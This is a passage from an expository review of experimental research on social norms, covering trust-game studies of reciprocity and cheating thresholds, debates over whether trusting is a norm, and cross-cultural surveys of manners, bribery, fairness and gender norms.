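Receivers' individual decisions, unlike the average, do contain some evidence of an obligation. When a sender sent only €1, the receiver had less money than the sender even before returning anything, yet 82 per cent of students would still have returned something. A wish to equalise the final payoffs cannot explain this, because every cent returned made them less equal. It is easier to explain if receivers thought that being sent money created a debt.

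### How beliefs about thresholds affected behaviour

Students returned more when they believed that senders needed more. Among those who returned at least what they thought the sender needed, each extra euro in that estimate was associated with about one more euro returned. Among those who returned less than that, each extra euro was associated with roughly half a euro more (37 to 63 cents, depending on the amount sent). Even receivers who knowingly cheated usually returned something.

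Butler and colleagues explain this with a model in which cheating has a moral cost. A receiver who returns r when he thinks that the sender's threshold is c gets utility

U = u(f(s) − r) − α[K + v(s) + γ(c − r)²] if r is less than c

and just u(f(s) − r) if he returns c or more. Here s is the amount sent, f(s) is what the receiver gets, and u is the value he puts on the money he keeps. The weight α measures how much he cares about acting morally. K is a fixed cost of cheating at all, v(s) is a cost that rises with the amount sent, and γ determines how fast the cost grows as he falls further short.

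A receiver who does not cheat returns exactly c, since returning more would leave him with less money without easing his conscience further. A receiver who cheats lowers his return until the value of keeping a little more no longer outweighs the extra moral cost. If c rises by a euro, the cheating receiver raises his return by less than a euro, because money becomes more valuable to him as he has less of it. If K were the only moral cost, a receiver would return either c or nothing.

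The term v(s) is included because cheating became rarer as senders sent more, after adjusting for the thresholds receivers attributed to senders. If cheating carried only a fixed cost, it should not have become rarer, because a receiver with more money gains more by it. People may think it worse to cheat someone who has made herself more vulnerable, or they may be rewarding the sender's kindness. When Butler and colleagues asked the extra group of 170 to choose an explanation of their returns, 42 per cent said they were compensating the sender for being at their mercy, 29 per cent said they were rewarding nice behaviour, and only 6 per cent said they were punishing senders who sent little.

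The link between thresholds and returns is a correlation, and part of it follows from how the economists divided the sample. Anyone they counted as a non-cheater must have returned at least the threshold that person attributed to senders, so within that group a high estimate always comes with a high return. The students also estimated other people's thresholds after deciding what to return, so they may have lowered their estimates to excuse what they had done. Butler and colleagues tested this by raising the top payment for an accurate estimate from €5 to €20 in later sessions. If students had been making excuses, the higher payment should have weakened the link between estimates and returns, but the link became slightly stronger.

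Projection is harder to rule out. Receivers' estimates of other people's thresholds correlated strongly with their own, as one would expect if people assume that others are like themselves. A student who thinks half is fair may return half for that reason and also assume that the sender wants half. But among receivers who attributed the same threshold to senders, those who would have demanded more for themselves were less likely to cheat, so a person's own threshold also predicted behaviour separately.

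An experiment can avoid these problems by varying the return that receivers are told is expected, as *Responding to (Un)Reasonable Requests* (Pelligra, Reggiani and Zizzo, 2016) did in a trust game. Receivers treated low requests as a justification for returning less, but tended to ignore high ones. Requests never systematically increased returns. Telling people that they owe more is evidently not enough to make them return more, although receivers may not have regarded a figure chosen by an experimenter as a genuine claim by the sender.

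Thresholds also mattered to senders. Students who saw a 90 per cent chance of not being cheated sent more than those who saw a 10 per cent chance. The difference was about half the average amount sent, after controlling for the return they expected and their attitudes to risk. Senders seem to dislike being cheated as well as losing money, though the effect was weaker among those who expected high returns.

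### Is there also a norm of trusting?

The thresholds concern what a receiver owes to someone who has trusted him. It is less clear whether a sender owes anyone her trust. A sender who keeps all her money prevents both players from gaining, and the receiver might reasonably take it as a sign that she thinks he would steal from her. But the money is hers, and she has not taken anything from anyone.

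Bicchieri, Xiao and Muldoon (2011), in *Trustworthiness is a social norm, but trusting is not*, tested this by asking about punishment. They reasoned that if there were a norm of trusting, people would expect others to punish those who broke it. Participants in their paid survey said how much they would reduce the payoff of a player who had behaved in a certain way, and predicted the most common answer. Most believed that most people would punish a receiver who failed to reciprocate, but not a sender who refused to trust. This held whether the players were strangers or friends.

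The result for friends is striking because refusing to trust a friend seems much more insulting than refusing to trust an anonymous stranger. If people do not expect punishment even then, they probably do not think the sender has broken a rule that others are entitled to enforce.

Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, in *Trust versus Rationality*, argue that people nevertheless feel obliged to trust. In their version of the game, a sender either keeps $5 or passes it to a partner, who then has $20 and can return $10 or keep everything. In two studies, they asked participants how likely the partner was to return the money, and what chance of winning they would need before betting $5 to win $10. On average, participants put the chance of return at 45 per cent in one study and 59 per cent in the other, but said they would need a chance of 62 and 75 per cent, respectively, to take the bet. If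 they had acted on their own answers, only 30 per cent would have sent the money in each study, but 64 per cent did so in one and 56 per cent in the other.

Dunning and colleagues rule out several explanations for this. Concern for the partner's income is unlikely to be the reason, because people were no more willing to make a bet when a win would also pay someone else. Senders also do not seem to be trying to impress anyone, since they trusted just as often when their decision was completely private.

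They also compared the trust game with a second game with the same payoffs, in which both players moved at once. They call it a prisoner's dilemma, although they acknowledge it does not meet the formal definition. The same students played both games.

| | First study (121 students) | Second study (97 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the partner in the trust game | 63% | 56% |
| Cooperated when both moved at once | 31% | 36% |
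| Estimated chance that the partner would cooperate, trust game | 44% | 49% |
| Estimated chance that the partner would cooperate, both moving at once | 39% | 34% |

The students were somewhat more optimistic about their partners in the trust game, but Dunning and colleagues found that this optimism explained only part of the difference in behaviour. When the researchers told students afterwards that the games were largely equivalent, many looked puzzled and went back through their questionnaires. When asked what the instructions reminded them of, other people compared the simultaneous game to poker, chess and roulette, and the trust game to doing someone a favour or giving a birthday present.

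Dunning and colleagues conclude that people trust because they think they should. On this view, trusting is a duty of respect, because refusing would imply that the partner is dishonest. People are reluctant to insult a stranger this way, even when they privately doubt his honesty. The main direct evidence is that people's reports of what they ought to do statistically explain the trust that their expectations and caution about risk do not.

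This evidence conflicts less directly with the survey by Bicchieri and colleagues than it may seem to. People who say they ought to trust are reporting a personal normative belief, whereas the survey measured what people expect others to punish. Someone can feel bound to trust a stranger without expecting anyone to object if she doesn't. Bicchieri would call this a social norm only if it also depended on what the person thought others did and expected of her. Dunning's results about feelings of obligation do not establish that it does.

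Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Heuristic Trust*, side with Bicchieri. They argue that trusting cannot be a general norm, because anyone who always trusted would be easy to exploit and because third parties do not punish those who refuse. But they accept that people regard senders as more moral the more they send. Trusting may therefore be like giving to charity, which people admire but do not demand. This seems the most plausible reading of the evidence so far, since it explains why many people feel they should trust but few would fine someone who did not.

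### Punishment as a test for norms

A fine is usually an expensive way to show disapproval, so Macko and Malawski, in *Is trusting a norm?*, looked for a cheaper one and chose avoiding the person in future. In two online experiments, participants chose a partner for a later task that could benefit both of them. The partner could be either a sender whose past behaviour they knew or a stranger. If participants thought badly of senders who had refused to trust, they should have preferred the stranger.

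In the first experiment, with 116 participants, people were more willing to choose senders who had sent something than senders who had sent nothing. The second, with 270 participants, was less conclusive, since only men who understood the game well preferred a stranger to a sender who had sent nothing. In both experiments, people were unwilling to fine senders for not trusting, as Bicchieri and colleagues had found.

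Macko and Malawski are right that an absence of fines does not prove an absence of disapproval, but their experiments give only weak support to a norm of trusting. The preference in the first experiment could be a reward for generous senders rather than a punishment for ungenerous ones. The comparison with a stranger is a better test, but it showed the effect in only one subgroup. People can also avoid someone without blaming them. A person who wants a productive partnership has good reason to avoid someone who won't take part in one, just as she might avoid a slow tennis partner whom she considers decent.

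Avoidance therefore tends to overcount breaches of norms, while fines tend to undercount them. People may avoid someone who has broken no norm, and they may not fine someone who has, because fining is costly or they think it is not their place. Breaches can also go unpunished because nobody notices them, as with the Moldovans in the swimming pool. Andrighetto, Grieco and Tummolini (2015), in *Perceived legitimacy of normative expectations motivates compliance with social norms*, found that people comply with expectations they regard as legitimate even when nobody is watching, so a norm can affect behaviour without the prospect of a sanction.

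Bicchieri and colleagues avoid some of these problems by asking what people expect others to punish, a question people can answer without paying for a fine or catching an offender. An expectation that most people would punish an act is good evidence that the group has a norm against it, particularly when people have no stake in the outcome and so no reason for revenge. The lack of such an expectation is weaker evidence that there is no norm, because people may expect a breach to cause offence or gossip without expecting a fine. Their case for a norm of trustworthiness is therefore stronger than their case against a norm of trusting.

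Dunning and colleagues report that making decisions private lowered the rate at which receivers returned money but not the rate at which senders trusted. This also suggests that others' opinions matter more to receivers, some of whom evidently return money partly because others would know if they did not. Senders' trust does not seem to depend on others knowing, which fits a personal sense of duty but gives no sign that a community enforces that duty.

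A more direct test would be to ask receivers the counterpart of the Rome question: how much would a sender have to send for them not to feel insulted? If most receivers named a positive amount, and senders knew they would, that would be good evidence of a shared standard of trusting, even if nobody wanted to impose a fine. If most said they would not feel insulted even if the sender sent nothing, the duty that Dunning and colleagues describe would look more like a private scruple.

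Expected punishment also does not show how much a norm requires. Suppose a sender sends €1 and the receiver returns €1 of his €8.05. He has returned what he owed by the break-even standard but is about €3 short by the equal-split standard. People who agree that "failing to reciprocate" deserves a fine could still disagree about whether to fine him, and only a question about amounts, like the one Butler and colleagues asked, would reveal that disagreement.

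## Trust games played in different societies

Researchers have run the trust game in dozens of countries since Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced it in 1995. In the original version, both players start with $10. The main results are the amounts people sent and returned, so it is unclear how much of a difference between two countries reflects a difference in norms.

### Averages from many experiments

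Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, pooled 162 of these experiments, with more than 23,000 participants. Senders in Africa sent less than senders in North America. Procedure also made a difference. People sent less when the experimenters paid only some players, chosen at random, or used a simulated partner. Receivers returned less if they were students, if they played both roles or if the multiplier was low.

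An earlier analysis by Johnson and Mislin, in *Cultures of Kindness*, covers 84 experiments in 29 countries. On average, senders passed on 51 per cent of their money and receivers returned 37 per cent of what they could. In a game that triples the money, returning a third repays the sender exactly, so returning 37 per cent gives her a profit of about a tenth of what she sent. Averages in individual experiments ranged from 9 to 89 per cent for sending and from 17 to 56 per cent for returning.

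Differences in procedure account for about 40 per cent of this variance in sending and about 30 per cent in returning. This makes it risky to compare countries using experiments that different teams designed. If one team tests students in one country and another tests villagers in a second country, the villagers will probably return more even if the two countries are alike.

When Johnson and Mislin also took account of the country, the share of variance explained rose to 68 per cent for sending and 75 per cent for returning. The increase may not be due to national culture alone, because a country's figure also reflects anything else that its experiments had in common. All four results from Bangladesh, for example, came from a single paper, so they could reflect one team's methods as well as Bangladeshi customs.

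### The same procedure in several countries

A single team can avoid some of these problems by running the same experiment everywhere. In *Decomposing trust and trustworthiness*, Ashraf, Bohnet and Piankov (2006) did this with 359 students in Moscow, Cape Town and Boston. Senders started with 100 units, worth $100 in Boston and about the same in purchasing power in the other cities, but only a few randomly chosen players received their winnings. On average, senders sent 45 units and receivers returned 27 per cent of what they got, or 81 units for every 100 sent.

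Neither figure differed significantly between the three countries, though Russians returned 6 or 7 percentage points more than white Americans after the researchers adjusted for personal characteristics. The largest difference was within South Africa, where white senders sent 52 units and non-white senders sent 33. Ashraf and colleagues connect this gap with a history of discrimination. A South African average would describe neither group, so a country is not always the right level for studying a community's conduct.

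The students also played a dictator game, which measured their generosity to someone who had done nothing for them. Those who gave half in that game returned about 15 percentage points more in the trust game than those who gave nothing. This generosity explained more of the variation in returns than the amount a receiver had been sent did. People in one country might therefore return more than people in another because they are more generous to everybody, even if neither group thinks receivers owe senders anything.

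Ashraf and colleagues asked senders how much they expected to get back. The answers were mostly close to the average return, which the article calls "the social norm". That average describes what receivers did, and the senders were reporting empirical expectations. The exception was senders who sent everything. They expected about 150 units, half of the receiver's 300, but receivers returned only about 100. These senders may have expected the return they considered fair, but the researchers did not ask them what was fair.

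Students may also differ from their compatriots. Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024), in *The determinants of trust*, therefore used samples representative of the general populations of Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and the United States, with 7,236 participants in all. An earlier OECD project, described in *Trust and its determinants* (2018), combined experiments with a long survey of representative samples in France, Germany, Italy, Korea, Slovenia and the United States. To explain why senders trust, Kovacs and colleagues tested motives such as tolerance of risk and conformity, and found that the return senders expected was relevant. But we cannot tell from a sender's motives how much she thinks a receiver owes her.

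Most trust games are also anonymous, and people may treat strangers differently from people they know. Buchan, Croson and Dawes (2002), in *Swift Neighbors and Persistent Strangers*, ran trust games in China, Japan, South Korea and the United States in which the receiver's return went to the original sender, to another member of a group formed for the experiment, or to a random participant. People cooperated less as the social distance grew, and the relation between sending and returning was different in each country.

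Lin and Gelfand, in *Do Conceptualizations and Measures of Trust Reflect a WEIRD Bias?*, argue that anonymous games make Western societies look more trusting than others. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) These games favour people who generally believe strangers are honest, whereas people in many societies rely on committed relationships. They add that more than 68 per cent of the studies in the 2011 meta-analysis used samples from North America or Europe, which together have 17 per cent of the world's population. Their argument also applies to norms, because a community could have strict rules about repaying relatives and neighbours but no settled view about repaying an anonymous stranger.

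### How likely trustworthiness has to be

In *Trust and the Reference Points for Trustworthiness in Gulf and Western Countries*, Bohnet, Herrmann and Zeckhauser measured how sure people want to be that a stranger will treat them well before they trust that person. They recruited 736 students in Kuwait, Oman, the United Arab Emirates, Switzerland and the United States for a simplified trust game with three possible outcomes.

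| Outcome | Sender gets | Receiver gets |
|---|---|---|
| Sender does not trust | 10 points | 10 points |
| Sender trusts, receiver rewards her | 15 points | 15 points |
| Sender trusts, receiver betrays her | 8 points | 22 points |

Each sender stated the minimum probability of meeting a trustworthy receiver that she would need in order to trust. Each receiver, without knowing about this question, said what he would do if trusted. The experimenters then calculated the percentage of receivers in the session who would reward trust. If that percentage was below the sender's minimum, both players got 10 points. Otherwise the sender trusted, and her own receiver's choice decided the payoffs.

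A sender had no reason to exaggerate, because her answer could not change the percentage. If she was willing to trust at 50 per cent but said 70, and the true figure was 60, she would miss a chance she wanted. Her minimum also did not depend on how trustworthy she thought people were, because it would be compared with the true figure rather than her guess.

A sender who cared only about her average winnings would trust at any probability above 2/7, or about 29 per cent, because 15p + 8(1 − p) equals 10 when p is 2/7. A sender who requires a higher probability may dislike being betrayed or may dislike risk in general. To separate these motives, Bohnet and colleagues offered other students the same payoffs but replaced the receiver's decision with a draw from an urn.

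| Country | Average minimum, trusting a person | Average minimum, drawing from an urn | Receivers who rewarded trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 61% | 44% | 43% |
| Oman | 72% | 47% | 31% |
| United Arab Emirates | 81% | 48% | 32% |
| Switzerland | 51% | 40% | 28% |
| United States | 54% | 32% | 29% |

In all five countries, people wanted better odds to trust a person than to bet on a draw from an urn, though the evidence was weaker in Switzerland. They evidently found it worse to lose money through betrayal than through bad luck.

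The average minimum for trusting was 70 per cent in the Gulf and 52 per cent in the West, and for the urn it was 46 and 36 per cent. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that the regional difference in trust comes mainly from intolerance of betrayal, but these averages do not clearly support that. The gap between the regions was 18 points in the trust game, but it was still 10 points with the urn, where nobody can betray anyone. The difference between the minimums for trusting a person and for the urn was also larger in the United States than in Kuwait. Kuwaiti women set about the same minimum for trusting as Western women, so the regional pattern does not hold for everyone in the Gulf.

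The two regions also differed in how they responded to incentives. In a second version of the game, which the researchers ran only in Oman and the United States, betrayal left the sender with 6 points instead of 8 and gave the receiver 24. This raised the break-even probability from 29 to 44 per cent. The Americans' average minimum rose by almost the same amount, from 54 to 69 per cent, but the Omanis' hardly changed, going from 72 to 71 per cent.

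Bohnet and colleagues also calculated the elasticity of trust, the percentage fall in the number of people who refuse to trust for each one per cent fall in the number who would betray. It was slightly above 1 in both Western countries, but in the Gulf it ranged from 0.21 in the Emirates to 0.81 in Kuwait. Making people more trustworthy would therefore persuade a smaller share of those who refuse to trust in the Gulf countries than in the Western ones.

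### What the reference point means

Bohnet and colleagues attribute these results to the level of trustworthiness people are used to, which they call a reference point. They argue that people in the Gulf deal mostly within personal networks, where a cheat loses his reputation and may be expelled, so betrayal is rare. In the West, contract law compensates people for broken agreements, which reduces the victim's loss but doesn't make betrayal as rare as it is in the Gulf. Someone used to a high level of trustworthiness will therefore find a given risk of betrayal harder to accept.

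In their model, a sender's minimum is the probability p at which trusting and not trusting are equally attractive:

p·v(15) + (1 − p)·v(8) + z(p, r) = v(10) + z(1, r)

Here v is the value of the money, and r is the reference point, meaning the probability of good treatment that the sender is used to. The term z is an extra gain or loss that rises with the actual probability, p, and falls with r. For the safe 10 points, p is 1, because nobody can betray a sender who does not trust, and r has less effect by assumption. A higher r therefore lowers the left side of the equation more than the right, so p has to rise to make them equal again.

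The experiment measured p but not r. Bohnet and colleagues inferred the difference in reference points from writings on Gulf societies and on Islamic and Western law. Their results fit the theory, but would also fit any other reason for disliking betrayal more, including a stricter norm against it. The researchers describe their experiments as five case studies and do not claim they are conclusive about either region.

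The reference point r is the proportion of people someone is used to finding trustworthy, so it is closer to an empirical expectation than a normative one. The minimum probability p shows how much risk of betrayal she will accept. Neither is a judgement of what a receiver owes. Two senders could agree that every receiver ought to choose 15 points each, but one might trust at 50 per cent and the other only at 80. A third might think that receivers owe nothing and still insist on 80 because she hates losing money. The cheating thresholds in the Rome study, by contrast, were amounts of money that a particular receiver would have to return.

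*The Elasticity of Trust*, a later chapter that builds on this work, argues that reference points help explain why some societies punish behaviour that others accept. That would make reference points more like norms. But people can get used to conduct they consider wrong, like the American nurses who expected colleagues to skip hand-washing but still thought they should wash their hands.

### Different standards or different compliance?

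Gulf and Western receivers behaved similarly. In the original version of the game, 37 per cent of Gulf receivers and 29 per cent of Western receivers rewarded trust, a difference that was not statistically significant. Whether receivers in the two regions behave alike or differently does not show whether the regions have the same norm.

For example, in each of three imaginary societies, a sender passes on 10 units and the receiver gets 30. Some receivers return exactly what their society thinks they owe, and the rest return nothing.

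| Society | Return that members think is owed | Receivers who return it | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 units | 60% | 9 units |
| B | 10 units | 90% | 9 units |
| C | 15 units | 80% | 12 units |

A and B have the same average return, although their standards differ. C has the same standard as A, but its average is higher because more people comply. Someone who saw only the averages would group A with B and conclude that C has a more demanding norm.

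The average return m equals cs + (1 − c)d, where s is the standard, c is the proportion of receivers who meet it exactly and d is the average return of everyone else. An observer who knows only m has one equation with three unknowns. This is an identification problem, meaning that several explanations would produce the same data. A larger sample of averages would not solve it.

Individual returns would suggest that A and B have different standards, but they are not enough to establish it. Returns would cluster at 15 in A and at 10 in B, but people in B could think they owe 15 and return 10 as a compromise, since even receivers in Rome who knowingly cheated usually returned something.

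The problem affects the finding, in the study of 84 experiments, that receivers returned less in countries with more ethnic diversity or greater income inequality. The amounts sent were not reliably related to either. An increase of one standard deviation in diversity or inequality went with a fall of about a third of a standard deviation in average returns. Johnson and Mislin suggest that people in divided societies are less sure what others do and expect, so they are less likely to share a norm of kindness. They also found that the relation with diversity was weaker in countries with more competitive markets, which they think spread common expectations.

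This is plausible, but their data on behaviour are average amounts sent and returned. Returns would also be lower if people in divided countries agreed on a lower standard, or if they held the same standard as people elsewhere and broke it more often.

To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask people in each society how much a receiver with 30 units ought to return, and what amount most others there would name. The answers would be on the same scale as the returns, so researchers could count how many receivers met the standard. They could pay for accurate answers to the second question, as in the two-step method. They should also ask people who have not played, whose answers are less likely to be self-serving. The Rome study asked a related question about amounts, but in only one city. Ashraf and colleagues compared three countries but asked senders only what they expected to get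 back.

In the Gulf study, asking people whether the receiver ought to choose 15 points each would have been enough to show whether Oman and the United States shared a standard. If nearly everyone in both countries had said yes, they would have shared a standard that about seven in ten receivers in each were willing to break, and the difference in senders' minimums would have needed another explanation, such as how much senders minded the breach. If most Omanis had said yes and most Americans had said no, the same conduct would have been a widespread violation in Oman but acceptable in the United States.

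## Surveys of how people in different countries judge behaviour

Researchers can ask people in two countries to judge the same act and compare their standards directly, without inferring those standards from behaviour. They first have to decide which group's standard they want to measure, because most people belong to several groups. A Chinese student at an American university may know both what her classmates think of a small tip and what people at home think of it.

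### One person, two norms

In *When in Rome*, Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022) tested whether students like her could report either norm on request. They used the coordination method, which pays people for matching one another's ratings. The participants were 155 students at a business school in the north-eastern United States, 109 of them born in the United States and 46 in 18 other countries. They read about a diner who can tip between nothing and 20 per cent on a $10 lunch, and about someone who can arrive for a library meeting between ten minutes early and half an hour late. The students first tried to match the ratings of another participant from the university and those of a participant born in their own country, in random order. Then they gave their own opinion.

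For tipping, the reference group made a clear difference. Forty-two of the students came from countries where, according to travel guides, people tip less than Americans do. The tip they rated most appropriate was about three percentage points lower when they were matching a compatriot than when they were matching someone from the university. On average, the foreign-born students themselves preferred a tip of 15.6 per cent but thought the norm at the university was 16.6. Among American-born students, the two figures were almost identical.

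The evidence on punctuality was weaker. Students from less punctual countries thought it best to arrive nearly five minutes early when matching someone from the university, and just over two minutes early when matching a compatriot. There were only 20 of these students, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The tipping result still shows that a norm always belongs to a particular group, since the same students gave different answers for different groups.

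When the students tried to match compatriots, their answers moved towards the travel guides' figures for their home countries, but not nearly all the way. Those figures average about 3.5 per cent for the 42 students, who chose 13 or 14 per cent. One reason may be that the compatriots were also studying in America and had grown used to its customs. Another may be that people can consider a tip very appropriate even if it is larger than custom requires. The guides are also an imperfect measure of norms, since one of them relied on service workers' reports of their average tip. Similarly, Krupka and colleagues took the American norm of punctuality from a survey about when the average American would arrive. Both figures are closer to descriptive averages than to norms, so the ratings need not be wrong where they differ from them.

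### Everyday manners and how to respond to bad ones

In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) compared norms on a much larger scale. They asked 25,422 people in 90 societies to rate how appropriate 15 kinds of behaviour are in ten situations. The behaviours included eating, singing, arguing and flirting, and the situations included a bus, a library, a job interview and a funeral. Each participant rated only some of the 150 combinations, on a six-point scale from "extremely inappropriate" to "extremely appropriate".

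People in different societies ranked the combinations of behaviour and situation in much the same order. Norms varied far more between situations than between societies, so someone who moves abroad will usually find the same rules for behaviour on a bus as at home.

The researchers also asked about the main objection to each behaviour. People generally agreed that kissing in a job interview is vulgar, that laughing out loud in a library is inconsiderate and that reading a newspaper at the cinema lacks sense. But societies weighted these objections differently. To find out why, Eriksson and his team asked participants to choose between two wrongs, such as causing someone pain and being disloyal to one's kin. In societies that put protecting individuals before loyalty, authority and purity, norms were more permissive overall but comparatively strict about inconsiderate behaviour. Sweden scored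 highest on this measure and Ethiopia lowest. According to the fitted model, their average ratings differ by about 0.9 points, a noticeable but modest gap on a six-point scale.

Eriksson's team also compared their results with ratings that other researchers had collected in 22 of the same societies about twenty years earlier. Overall, norms had changed very little, though crying had become more acceptable in all 22 societies, and flirting and arguing had become less acceptable in most of them.

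People agree less about what to do when someone misbehaves. For *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* (2021), Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues surveyed 22,863 people, about four-fifths of them students. Participants rated the act in each of ten scenarios, such as someone singing in a library or using up a group's shared resource, and four possible responses to it. In two of the scenarios the act was itself a response, a person physically confronting an offender, so the survey produced ratings for that too. The table shows the average ratings, from 0 to 5, and how they correlated with a country's median income.

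| Response | Average rating | Correlation with median income |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 2.67 | 0.45 |
| Making an angry remark | 2.61 | −0.36 |
| Gossiping about the offender | 2.40 | 0.58 |
| Avoiding the offender | 2.02 | −0.37 |
| Physical confrontation | 1.80 | −0.67 |

In nearly every country, the worse people thought an act was, the more appropriate they considered angry remarks, gossip and avoidance in response. The highest-rated response was an angry remark in 26 countries and doing nothing in the other 31. Gossip was the only sanction that people in richer countries rated as more appropriate than people in poorer ones did.

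A test that relies on expected fines, like the one for a norm of trusting, may therefore miss more norms in countries where people prefer gossip.

### Bribery, luck and merit

People in different countries disagree more about bribery than about manners. In *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*, Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues ran an online game with 2,506 people (average age 23) in nine countries. An investor could offer a public servant a "side payment" that could leave both better off. If the public servant accepted, a third person lost 15 of her 25 points. In one version, a fourth player, the monitor, could give up points to report the investor.

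After the game, participants used the coordination method to rate how appropriate it would be for someone in their own country to offer, take or report the payment, and they had to match their compatriots' ratings. The researchers then subtracted the rating for not doing each action from the rating for doing it. The difference can range from −2 to 2 and is positive when people thought doing the action was more appropriate than not doing it.

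| Country | Offering a bribe | Taking a bribe | Reporting a bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −0.31 | −1.02 | 1.03 |
| United Kingdom | −0.25 | −0.81 | 0.97 |
| Germany | −0.27 | −0.76 | 0.96 |
| China | 0.42 | −0.33 | 0.49 |
| Bangladesh | 0.10 | −0.12 | 0.73 |
| Ghana | 0.13 | −0.25 | 0.34 |
| Uganda | −0.07 | −0.29 | 0.71 |
| Nigeria | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Kenya | 0.11 | −0.19 | 0.64 |

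In all nine countries, participants thought it better to report a bribe than to stay silent, and they judged taking one more harshly than offering one. But in five countries they thought it more appropriate to offer a bribe than not to, and in Nigeria they thought the same about taking one. The study used the neutral phrase "side payment" instead of "bribe", which may have made participants more lenient.

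The samples also differed in ways that could affect the comparison. Women made up 72 per cent of the Chinese participants but 28 per cent of those in Bangladesh and Ghana. Business and economics students made up 86 per cent of the sample in Bangladesh and 7 per cent in Uganda. When Alysandratos and colleagues adjusted for such characteristics, they still found that participants in the other eight countries were more accepting of taking bribes than Americans. Participants in the United Kingdom, Germany and Uganda did not differ significantly from Americans in how accepting they were of offering bribes.

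Participants who had played the monitor rated offering and taking bribes as less acceptable than other participants did, and reporting bribes as more acceptable. The computer had assigned the roles at random, so the role must have caused the difference. A norm rating can therefore depend on what the rater has just been doing, even when raters earn money for matching their compatriots' ratings. In the Maastricht experiment, however, having just played the dictator had no significant effect.

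Countries also disagree about whether people may keep what they gain by luck. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Across the World*, studied this with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Participants made decisions about real online workers' bonuses, which depended on either performance or a lottery. Worldwide, the source of an inequality affected people's acceptance of it much more than the cost of redistribution did. On average, people accepted inequality more readily when it came from work than from chance. According to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release about the study, this view was most common in richer, more equal and more individualistic democracies. In China and India, people were much more willing to accept inequality that came from luck, and most opposed redistributing such gains.

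### Judgements compared with choices

Only some of these surveys record how people behave as well as what they judge to be right. House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2020), in *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, studied both in eight societies. What members of a society judged to be right predicted how generously other adults there behaved. In middle childhood, children became more responsive to newly introduced norms in similar ways across the societies, at about the stage when differences in generosity between societies appeared.

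This suggests that norms help to explain why generosity varies between societies, though people may also come to think that whatever is common is right. Across the 150 combinations of behaviour and situation in the 90-society study, how common people thought a behaviour was and how appropriate they found it had a correlation of 0.84. Eriksson and colleagues point out that each could influence the other. A correlation this high still allows exceptions like the nurses' hand-hygiene rule.

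### When people misjudge their compatriots

Averaging people's private opinions can give a very different result from asking them what other people in their country think. *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?* (Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence, from a survey of 66,214 people in nationally representative samples from 60 countries. Half of the survey concerned the statement "Women should have the freedom to work outside of the home", and the other half concerned whether the government and companies should give women priority when hiring for leadership positions. After saying whether they agreed, participants estimated how many of 100 random men and 100 random women in their country would agree. The table gives averages across countries.

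| Group | Women's freedom to work, actual support | Estimated support | Priority for women in leadership jobs, actual support | Estimated support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 88% | 60% | 60% | 42% |
| Women | 94% | 81% | 73% | about 73% |
| Everyone | 91% | 71% | 67% | 58% |

In every country, a majority supported women's freedom to work, but people on average underestimated that support. The error ranged from about 7 percentage points in Indonesia to 33 in Tanzania. Brazilians underestimated men's support by 46 points, so their average guess was at most 54 per cent.

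The average estimate of support for women's freedom to work was still well above half, so the error falls short of pluralistic ignorance, as it did among the nurses. Views about leadership jobs provide clearer examples. Averaged across countries, 60 per cent of men supported giving women priority for these jobs, but people estimated that only 42 per cent did. In Poland, people overestimated women's support for the policy, which was 35 per cent, while the average estimate was about 69 per cent.

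Bursztyn and colleagues attribute these errors mainly to people overestimating how common minority opinions are and exaggerating the difference between men and women. The overestimation may partly reflect vague or careless guessing. If nearly everyone supports something, a wrong guess will usually be too low, because no one can guess more than 100 out of 100. But careless guessing cannot explain why people misjudged men's views so much more than women's. Men's and women's actual support for women's freedom to work differed by only 6 points, but people estimated a gap of about 22.

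The gap between actual and estimated support could also arise if people lied about their own opinions to appear respectable. To test this, Bursztyn's team asked 1,006 Americans whether they supported giving women priority for leadership jobs. Some answered directly, while others used a procedure that adds randomness to the answers so that researchers cannot tell what any individual thinks. Support was 35 per cent with one method and 32 per cent with the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. In the worldwide survey, the interviewer's gender made almost no difference. Participants also gave similar estimates whether they were asked how many people would "say that they agree" or how many would "truly agree". Some dishonesty may remain, particularly where dissent is risky, but it is unlikely to account for a gap of 20 points.

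Other researchers have found the same pattern. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute (BFI) describes an earlier study in Saudi Arabia in which the vast majority of men privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. *Are men's preferences for couple equity misperceived?* reports a survey of 24,000 people in six countries. Most men wanted to share household tasks equally with their partners, but people underestimated how many men did. When the researchers told participants the true figure, participants changed their own preferences as well as their estimates. Private opinions evidently depend in part on what people believe others think, so correcting a mistake about a norm can change the opinions a later survey records.

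### Who takes part in the surveys

Bursztyn's team used the Gallup World Poll, which draws random samples of each country's residents aged 15 and over. Many other researchers recruit anyone they can reach. In the 90-society study, at least 55 per cent of participants were students, and the average age was 27. Participants' religious beliefs and views on subjects such as abortion and divorce correlated strongly with those in representative surveys. This makes the comparison between countries more credible, but it does not show that young students rate manners the same way older people do.

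Only 15,599 of the 25,422 participants passed the attention checks, and the pass rate differed greatly between societies. The main conclusions about differences between societies held when Eriksson and colleagues excluded everyone who had failed. Some results for particular societies are still uncertain, because an average of only 54 people in each society rated a given combination, and in some cases only one person did.

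Surveys can also omit questions in the countries where the answers would be most informative. To satisfy local ethics reviewers, the researchers left out kissing in Saudi Arabia and both kissing and flirting in Kuwait. The two countries might well have differed from others on these behaviours, so leaving them out could make norms look slightly more uniform across countries than they are.

### Language and the use of rating scales

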